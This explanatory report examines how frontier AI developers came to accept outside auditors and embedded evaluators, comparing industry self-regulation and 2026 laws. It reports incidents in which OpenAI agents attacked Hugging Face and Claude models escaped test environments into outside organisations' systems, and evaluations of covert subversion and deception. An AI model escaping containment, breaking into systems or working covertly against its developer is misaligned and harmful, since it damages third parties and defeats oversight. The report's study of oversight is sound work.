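Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might not be able to put the strictest safeguards in place by itself. For example, Anthropic cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

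Competition is therefore only part of the explanation, although Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. A company that wants to weaken a promise has an obvious interest in blaming its rivals. But if rivals made no difference, it would be odd for Anthropic to write them into the new policy, which it did in an appendix with three scenarios:

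- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay if it has to.
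- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a serious effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is the kind of conditional promise that could settle the audit game, but its condition is hard to meet. If each of five competitors independently has a 90% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five do is only 59%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about what happens inside other companies, and an outside auditor is the most obvious source. Anthropic nearly acknowledges this in its policy, where it expects such commitments to help only to the extent that developers invest in showing others that they take safety seriously.

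None of the three scenarios requires a delay when the race is close and at least one serious competitor is careless. *Racing to the Precipice* predicts the most corner-cutting in that case, which may well be the most likely one. The appendix was still in the table of contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July.

People disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. A commenter there replied that the old policy had clearly been presented as unconditional, and that Anthropic's staff had not described it otherwise in conversation. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic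 had broken its commitments, and he asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. The dispute matters for competition because rivals may now put less faith in any safety pledge, including a conditional one.

Anthropic went in the other direction on outside review, making commitments that don't depend on what competitors do. Under the new policy, it must give at least one external reviewer a nearly unredacted copy of its risk report whenever the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. It will ask the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days. It also promised to commission an outside check, about once a year, on whether it had followed the policy's main procedures.

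The review requirement has loopholes, since Anthropic decides whether a model counts as highly capable, and it said in February that none of its current models required the review. Still, it loosened a promise that could have made it fall behind competitors and tightened one that brings only some extra staff work and embarrassment. The audit game predicts this, since developers should find it easiest to act alone when they give up little by doing so. The spread of safety policies also fits this prediction. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, when adopting a framework required little beyond writing it.

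### OpenAI's clause about rivals

When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its required safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It reasoned that such a release would raise the level of danger in the world, and that its own safeguards could then do less to reduce it.

To use the clause, OpenAI has to confirm that the situation has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

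This argument has some merit, because a model's refusal to answer dangerous questions protects fewer people if anyone can download another model that will answer them. But it is weaker for risks that add up. A second company whose agents can escape makes another escape more likely, no matter how many agents the first company has let loose. Being safer than the least careful developer is also a low standard if that developer has hardly any safeguards.

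Anthropic's clause about careful competitors can raise its standards, while OpenAI's allows it to lower its standards when a rival behaves badly. Both clauses make one company's safety depend on another's, as the theory predicts. Each company also judges its rivals for itself. Where a rival's safeguards are private, an independent audit would give everyone a better basis for those judgements.

### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

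Two older American industries tried to solve the same problem by regulating themselves after disasters.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and spread good practice. A serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees judged that the institute had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

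In 1984, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and that most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt.

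The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could decide by how much, and in principle using less paper in its offices would count. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, its chief executive signed the result, and nobody outside had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

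*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists three ways such a programme can fail: free-riding, adverse selection and moral hazard. Companies can stay out and still benefit, as Jennifer Nash observes of trade associations' lobbying. The worst companies may be the most eager to join, because they most need the cover. Members may also adopt the codes on paper and do little else.

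King and Lenox tracked 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They took the toxic emissions that plants must report to the government, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. About 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and about 160 did by 1996.

Members started out dirtier than non-members in the same business. They also improved more slowly relative to the rest of the industry, by a small but statistically significant 0.045 points a year on a scale where companies typically differed by about 0.8. When King and Lenox compared companies with themselves before and after joining or leaving, the estimate was still negative but could have been due to chance. They concluded that the programme had probably not made its members improve faster, and were more cautious about whether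 it had slowed them down.

Emissions fell by nearly half across the industry. In the company-level estimates, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points from 1990, and members' by about 2. The plant-level estimates show a smaller gap, with members' rate rising about half as much as non-members'. King and Lenox suggest one possible explanation, that Responsible Care drew attention to the companies outside it. If so, staying out was embarrassing, as in the second version of the audit game, and companies could avoid the embarrassment by joining, without doing much work.

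The study's statistical models explain only a small part of the differences in improvement, and emissions don't measure some things the codes covered, such as preparation for accidents. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

INPO's assessments could lead to government sanctions. It twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In the audit game, the threat of a shutdown is a penalty well above 3, while the penalty for a chemical company that ignored the codes was close to zero.

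King and Lenox note that, besides having sanctions, the nuclear industry had fewer companies and regulation that reduced competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety had less reason to fear losing customers to one that spent less. With only two cases, nobody can say how much of INPO's success came from the regulator. Frontier AI also has few leading companies, but they compete much more fiercely. Without sanctions, a club of AI developers would therefore probably do worse than INPO would have.

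Developers may not be able to create the sanctions themselves. King and Lenox note that antitrust law, which bars companies from conspiring against competitors or customers, often limits how far members of an industry can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. They suggest leaving enforcement to informed outsiders, such as a regulator or independent certifiers, who can find out what a company is doing and have no commercial reason to spare or harm it.

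Responsible Care moved in that direction. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that the industry had added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping to improve Responsible Care.

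## Did the incidents of 2026 make developers admit outside evaluators?

American nuclear operators and chemical companies began to regulate themselves after disasters. AI developers had a much smaller shock in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. By mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The break-in probably contributed to these decisions. But both companies had been expanding evaluators' access before July, and resignations, a rival's pledge, political pressure and a share offering came within the same few months.

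| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | METR reviews an Anthropic risk report for the first time |
| 16 February to 16 March 2026 | METR assesses internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI |
| June | Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls for mandatory third-party testing |
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 21 July to 11 August | METR and Redwood Research inspect OpenAI's monitoring from inside |
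| End of July | Anthropic discloses that its models entered outsiders' systems during tests |
| 12 September | Amodei pledges to embed evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promises the same |
| 18 September | Anthropic names Accenture as its first embedded evaluator |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces employee-like access for METR |
| 26 October | Anthropic files for its share offering |
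| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |

### From the break-in to the pledges

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Their experience suggests that outside investigations need more people and more time.

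Anthropic had a problem too. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed off, then got into the real systems of outside organisations. METR also took on the investigation of those incidents.

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models and pledged to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic. About two and a half hours after Amodei's post on X, Altman posted a promise that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI had posted within about an hour of Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed after about nine. These intervals come from the posts' identification numbers, which encode the time of posting and appear in the links in AI Evaluator Forum's open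 letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

Two and a half hours is long enough to decide that silence would look bad, but not to work out which internal systems outsiders may enter. OpenAI's fuller statement later that month was already more guarded. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI wanted developers and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing, and wanted developers to be able to protect sensitive information.

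### Anthropic chooses a business partner, then METR

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, and that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation directly. The two companies had not yet settled what Accenture could see or how it would report its findings.

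Accenture also makes money by helping its clients adopt Claude. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. In an open letter published on the same day as the evaluation agreement, the AI Evaluator Forum asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture fails that condition. It is more likely to meet the looser one that Anthropic published in October, which is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally.

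Anthropic conceded much more in its agreement with METR four weeks later. Six METR employees received Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk-assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

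METR's access is the top level of a system that Anthropic is still developing. Reuters describes three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is here, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- In the second tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact, and they can challenge the redactions in public.
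- The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. Only METR has it.

Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review, so the lowest tier can serve as a trial period. A trial is sensible for a company that has never worked with an evaluator before, but it also means that Anthropic decides which evaluators move to a higher tier.

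Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and he expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He would still prefer to have the programme than go without it.

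METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major publication after the announcement, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't check whether METR chose the right one.

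For that assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the "narrowly defined redactions" that Reuters had reported three weeks earlier. The assessment may have been done under separate terms, or the new terms may be less generous in practice than they sounded. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted important evidence, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

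### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced separate jobs for four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will test four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to work covertly against its developer: that training did not encourage it, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

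METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour). METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Mother Jones noticed a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed to a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitoring.

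Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. It will monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Transluce will review whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the pilot's terms, and the table compares them with Apollo's and with those Anthropic announced for METR.

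| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Number not stated; OpenAI approves each one |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Covert subversion by models, and whether safeguards would detect it | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
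| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Pre-approved researchers, according to Mother Jones |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined; METR may dispute it in public | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce may say if this affected its conclusions |
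| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on what staff said | Own report, but no results about internal-only models |

The last restriction on Transluce is severe. If its staff test a model that OpenAI uses only internally and find that it deceives people, Transluce can't publish that result. The full findings, including any that Transluce can't publish, go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved and which it declined.

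The main restriction on Apollo is that it can't publish anything it learns only from OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally states that it is true. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that somebody turned off a monitor during part of a training run, Apollo needs either that statement or independent confirmation, such as from the logs, before it can publish the claim.

The rule has some merit because employees can be mistaken about work outside their own team, and a formal statement puts the company on record. But if only three people knew about the monitor, a request for attestation could reveal to OpenAI who talked. Staff have particular reason to worry about this after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

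### Did OpenAI give employee-level access?

Transluce itself says the incidents did not make developers admit outside evaluators. It writes that it has more access than outside evaluators have generally had, but that this is "not comparable" to the access employees have. This is strong evidence because Transluce has strong reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI and hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027.

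Other critics focused on contact with staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She explains that employees help an evaluator find its blind spots. Without their help, an evaluator may not realise that it has requested the wrong documents.

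OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. It told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. OpenAI has reasonable grounds for starting cautiously. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year, and a similar theft from an evaluator with deep access would do far more damage.

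The phased approach is harder to accept because Altman promised employee-like access, which OpenAI's agreements don't provide. The agreements still allow much more access than OpenAI did before. In the monitoring pilot that began in July, two researchers had at most 16 working days each, or about 1.5 person-months in total. Under the new agreements, Apollo alone will have 24 person-months.

### What the incidents changed, and what was already changing

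Developers had been sharing confidential material with METR for months before the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts. For its May 2026 review, METR also received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Between the two reviews, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models. If evaluators' access had kept growing, some of them might have had desks at developers' offices by 2027 even without an incident.

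The dates of OpenAI's monitoring pilot support this. OpenAI's August technical report on the attack says that on 20 July the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers. METR and Redwood started work on the pilot the next day, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A company is unlikely to negotiate access to its internal code in a day, so OpenAI had probably arranged the pilot before it knew that its agents were responsible.

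Amodei had also been moving in this direction before July. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he argued that political institutions were too slow to keep up with events. He called for a law requiring qualified third parties to test models for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. The Decoder reports that he cited Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview, which had disrupted cybersecurity worldwide, as evidence that transparency laws were no longer enough.

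But a law would have bound Anthropic's rivals as well, whereas in September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluation without waiting for them. The incidents are a plausible reason for his new willingness to go first. They showed that a model can do damage before its release, and they made refusing scrutiny more embarrassing for every developer, as in the second version of the audit game.

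The incidents alone don't explain the timing well. Amodei waited about two months after the attack on Hugging Face and about six weeks after Anthropic disclosed its own incidents. He may have needed that time to understand what had happened or to persuade colleagues, or something else may have prompted him in September.

### Resignations and a rival's promise

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) places Amodei's essay directly after the departures of Anthropic researchers who warned publicly about the dangers of AI. One well-publicised resignation came only days before the essay. The departures fit the essay's date better than the incidents do, though the essay may have been in draft for weeks. The two causes may also be connected, since researchers who were already worried had more reason to leave after models had escaped from tests.

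Staff pressure explains OpenAI's behaviour less well. The company dismissed the three safety researchers while it was negotiating with evaluators, and one of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. A company admitting evaluators to please its safety staff would hardly treat them this way. The dispute may still have put outside pressure on OpenAI. CNBC reports that the company said in its public reply that it was finalising contracts with assessors and would announce details within weeks.

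The obvious explanation for OpenAI's pledge is that it was matching Anthropic. Altman answered Amodei directly and within hours, although nothing had happened at OpenAI that day to change his mind about outside evaluators. Matching explains much less about the terms. By November OpenAI could see exactly what Anthropic had given METR, and it chose to give METR a narrower task. A public promise to match is easy to make and the press notices it at once, while differences between the contracts come out later and take effort to understand.

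Matching also can't explain why Anthropic moved first or why its terms improved in October. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October, but that talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October. OpenAI had not yet announced a programme to match. The evaluators may have had more influence, because few organisations can do this work, they had just published their minimum conditions, and a pledge to embed evaluators means little if the respected ones refuse to take part.

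### Regulation and share offerings

Both companies had an interest in showing that voluntary scrutiny could work. Reuters notes that AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to make AI safer without slowing it down. Companies would naturally prefer that to a law that might slow it down. But Amodei had asked for such a law in June, and the federal government was hardly threatening one in the autumn, when President Trump was praising AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

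The White House Accord came 17 days after the pledges, so it can't have caused them unless the companies already knew it was coming. It may have made them harder to abandon. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* claims OpenAI admitted that political pressure had forced it to act, but in the sentence it quotes, OpenAI wrote only that the assessments "support our commitments" under the Accord. Zvi noticed that OpenAI mentioned the Accord but not Altman's pledge. The Accord is easier for OpenAI to keep because it doesn't specify employee-level access.

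California's lawsuit is an even less likely cause. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day of OpenAI's announcement, but Transluce's account of its agreement is dated 13 November. OpenAI may have expected legal trouble, but the lawsuit itself came too late to explain the agreements.

METR's November report led some people to call for new rules because of its conclusions about AI speeding up research at Anthropic, according to NPR. If Anthropic hoped that embedded evaluators would make new regulation seem unnecessary, the report worked against that. Anthropic could have foreseen this risk when it gave up its veto.

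The share offering fits Anthropic's timing well, since the company announced METR's access 11 days before it filed its prospectus. A company about to sell shares to the public has good reason to look responsible, and to learn about serious faults before its new shareholders do. But a cautious finance department would normally keep out outsiders with a right to publish until the shares were sold. Trade secrets also matter more to a company seeking a very high valuation, which could help explain why both companies pressed for control over publication.

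Neither company gives its share price as a reason, but neither would be expected to. Anthropic says that more powerful models need more demanding assessments, and that it can't publish all the evidence itself because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. ITPro quotes OpenAI making a similar argument about growing risks. These reasons are probably sincere, but they were just as true in the spring, so they don't explain why the companies acted in the autumn.

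### The developers that did not follow

Google and Meta are the most useful comparison. Both gave METR access to internal models in early 2026, and both signed the Accord. Hassabis publicly supported embedded evaluators the day Amodei published his essay. Yet neither company had publicly announced an embedded programme by late November. Together, earlier work with METR, a rival's pledge and the Accord were evidently not enough to produce one.

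On 27 August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to make test results for proprietary models easier to trust. This method could let a developer and a tester work together without revealing their secrets to each other, which would address the fear of leaks. It cannot replace an evaluator who can question staff or notice that nobody is watching a test environment.

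xAI had also signed the Accord, and Musk had welcomed Amodei's proposal faster than Altman did. But xAI has announced no embedded evaluators.

Anthropic and OpenAI embedded outside evaluators, but Google and Meta did not. At least two differences between the pairs could each explain this. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents committed the break-ins that dominated the news, and both were private companies expected to make large share offerings, whereas Google's parent company and Meta have been publicly traded for many years. Other differences could also explain it, such as the number of employees who joined because they worried about AI. With only four companies and several differences between them, nobody can separate the causes.

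The order of events rules out causes that came too late, such as the lawsuit, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would have done in a year without incidents. Most likely, the incidents sharply accelerated a gradual increase in access, resignations helped determine when Anthropic acted, and OpenAI then followed because silence would have looked bad. The first claim has the strongest support, because access was clearly growing before July and grew much faster afterwards. The claim about the resignations is weaker because it rests on little more than their date.

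Better evidence should come in 2027. Apollo's four-month pilot will end in the spring, and Transluce and OpenAI plan to start a broader assessment early in the year. If OpenAI extends the programme after news of the Hugging Face attack has faded, embarrassment can't be the only reason. If the pilots end and nothing replaces them, it will look as though the incidents were the main cause and their effect was short-lived.

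## What have laws and government programmes changed?

On 6 July 2026, Illinois enacted the first American law that requires frontier developers to hire outside auditors. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face five days later, so the attack can't explain the law. The audits don't start until 2028, and for now most of the outside testing that governments have arranged depends on the developers' consent. No American law requires developers to let outsiders test a model before release. The European Union comes closest to requiring it, with a code that companies can decline to sign.

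The table lists the main instruments, roughly in order from the weakest to the strongest commitment to outside assessment. In the American laws, 10²⁶ (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) refers to the number of computing operations used to train a model.

| Instrument | Who is covered | What outsiders assess | Who assesses | Start | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Capabilities that affect national security | CAISI | 2024; last three in May 2026 | None |
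| UK testing | Developers that agree to it | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards | AISI | 2023 | None |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Whether internal controls work | Outside auditor or evaluator | September 2026 | None |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require $500 million in revenue | Nothing compulsory; developers disclose any outside role | Developer's choice | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
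| New York's RAISE Act | Similar | Nothing compulsory | Developer's choice | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and its code | Developers of models presumed risky above 10²⁵ operations | Severe risks, with exceptions | Independent evaluators, under the code | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | Independent auditor, yearly | January 2028 | Up to $3 million per violation |
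| FRONTIER Act (a federal bill) | Two tiers, by revenue and spending | Compliance; for the largest, also adequacy | Independent auditor; licensed verifier | About a year after enactment | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

### Testing by agreement

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's testing office, now called CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them on 5 May 2026. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) describes this as a shift from the Trump administration's earlier hands-off approach. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations with fewer than 200 staff, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. The article counts these five companies as all the major frontier laboratories, which leaves out Meta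 and every Chinese developer.

The British institute also relies on developers' consent, since no British law requires them to give it access to their models. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

In return, developers benefit from classified expertise free of charge. Cooperation also improves a company's political standing. The Next Web interprets the agreements partly as a way to show goodwill before Congress makes testing compulsory, and the timing supports this interpretation. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. When the three companies signed, the White House was considering an executive order on model reviews.

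President Trump signed that order on 2 June. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that it set up a pre-release review of the most capable models but left participation voluntary. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists less burdensome regulation among the order's aims. The companies may have volunteered in the hope that the review would stay voluntary, and it did, but nobody outside the White House can tell whether their agreements influenced the decision.

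CAISI can't demand documents or delay a release, and a company can leave whenever it likes. A developer that found a dangerous ability in its own model could legally skip the test and release the model anyway. An agreement doesn't guarantee that the government tests every model, either. Anthropic has had one since 2024, but the *AI Safety Index* named no American government tester for Claude Opus 4.7. (CAISI may have tested it without anyone announcing the fact.)

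Politics can also disrupt a government tester. The Next Web reports that the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in conflict with the administration. Private evaluators don't have this problem, but they have others.

### The White House Accord

The accord that Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026 calls for four layers of checks on companies' models. A company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (as quoted by NPR) checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

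The word "or" makes this easy to satisfy. A team that spends months inside a company qualifies, but a team that runs tests for a few days might too. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the accord's six signatories: the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as an instruction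 to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

The accord could still matter in two ways. Its text allows for lawmakers to adopt its measures later, and they would have a draft that the industry has already accepted. Also, a company that advertises its compliance is making a factual claim, which a state can challenge if it is false. California's suit against OpenAI already includes a similar challenge to the company's promises of secure test environments.

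### California and New York settle for disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks. The report that accompanies each new model must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but a developer can comply by reporting that none were. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027.

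Campaigners pushed for mandatory audits in both states, but neither final law included the provision, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A bill in the New York State Senate would restore part of it by having an unaffiliated party verify that the developer follows its framework.

These laws turn some voluntary promises into legal duties. Anthropic promised in February to commission an outside check on its main safety procedures about once a year. If Anthropic includes that promise in the framework it publishes under SB 53, California can penalise the company for breaking it. The drawback is that lawyers may advise companies to put less in their frameworks.

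California went further in September, but its new laws regulate auditors rather than developers. Governor Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It directs the state to qualify and designate independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that assess AI systems (ISE Magazine, *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*). A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. CIO Dive describes the two laws as a framework for audits and does not mention any duty on developers to commission one.

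Under an earlier version of SB 813, the designated bodies could check whether a system obeyed state law or assess it against an "advanced safety standard" that went beyond the law, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, presented it as California taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to. Buyers and other states that want an audit now have, or will soon have, an official list to choose from.

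### Europe's code and its two exceptions

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. NPR describes outside evaluation as an EU recommendation. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act.

A company that signs the safety chapter commits to having qualified independent evaluators test its model for severe risks, in addition to its own tests. The company can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through a full assessment. It can also skip them if it searched early enough, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator.

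Both exceptions are reasonable but leave room for evasion. The developer is the first to judge whether its new model is "similarly safe", and the Deep Think case shows how a company can treat a much stronger system as covered by an old assessment. A developer may also search for evaluators in good faith and find none, because the field is so small.

The EU has stronger powers than any American or British testing office. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers, evaluate models itself or through experts it appoints, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. If Anthropic's revenue in the second half of 2026 only matched the first half's $16.3 billion, a fine of 3% of its annual revenue would be almost $1 billion.

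### Illinois requires an audit every year

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the findings. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit duty as a significant step beyond California's and New York's laws.

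The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include following its own published framework. The report must also describe any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain what kind of material it removed and why.

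The auditor checks whether a developer has complied with its own framework, not whether the framework is adequate. The auditor doesn't have to test a model, and nothing is required before a release. A developer can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read it on the premises and take no copies. The law refers only to "materials" and gives no explicit right to interview staff or inspect systems.

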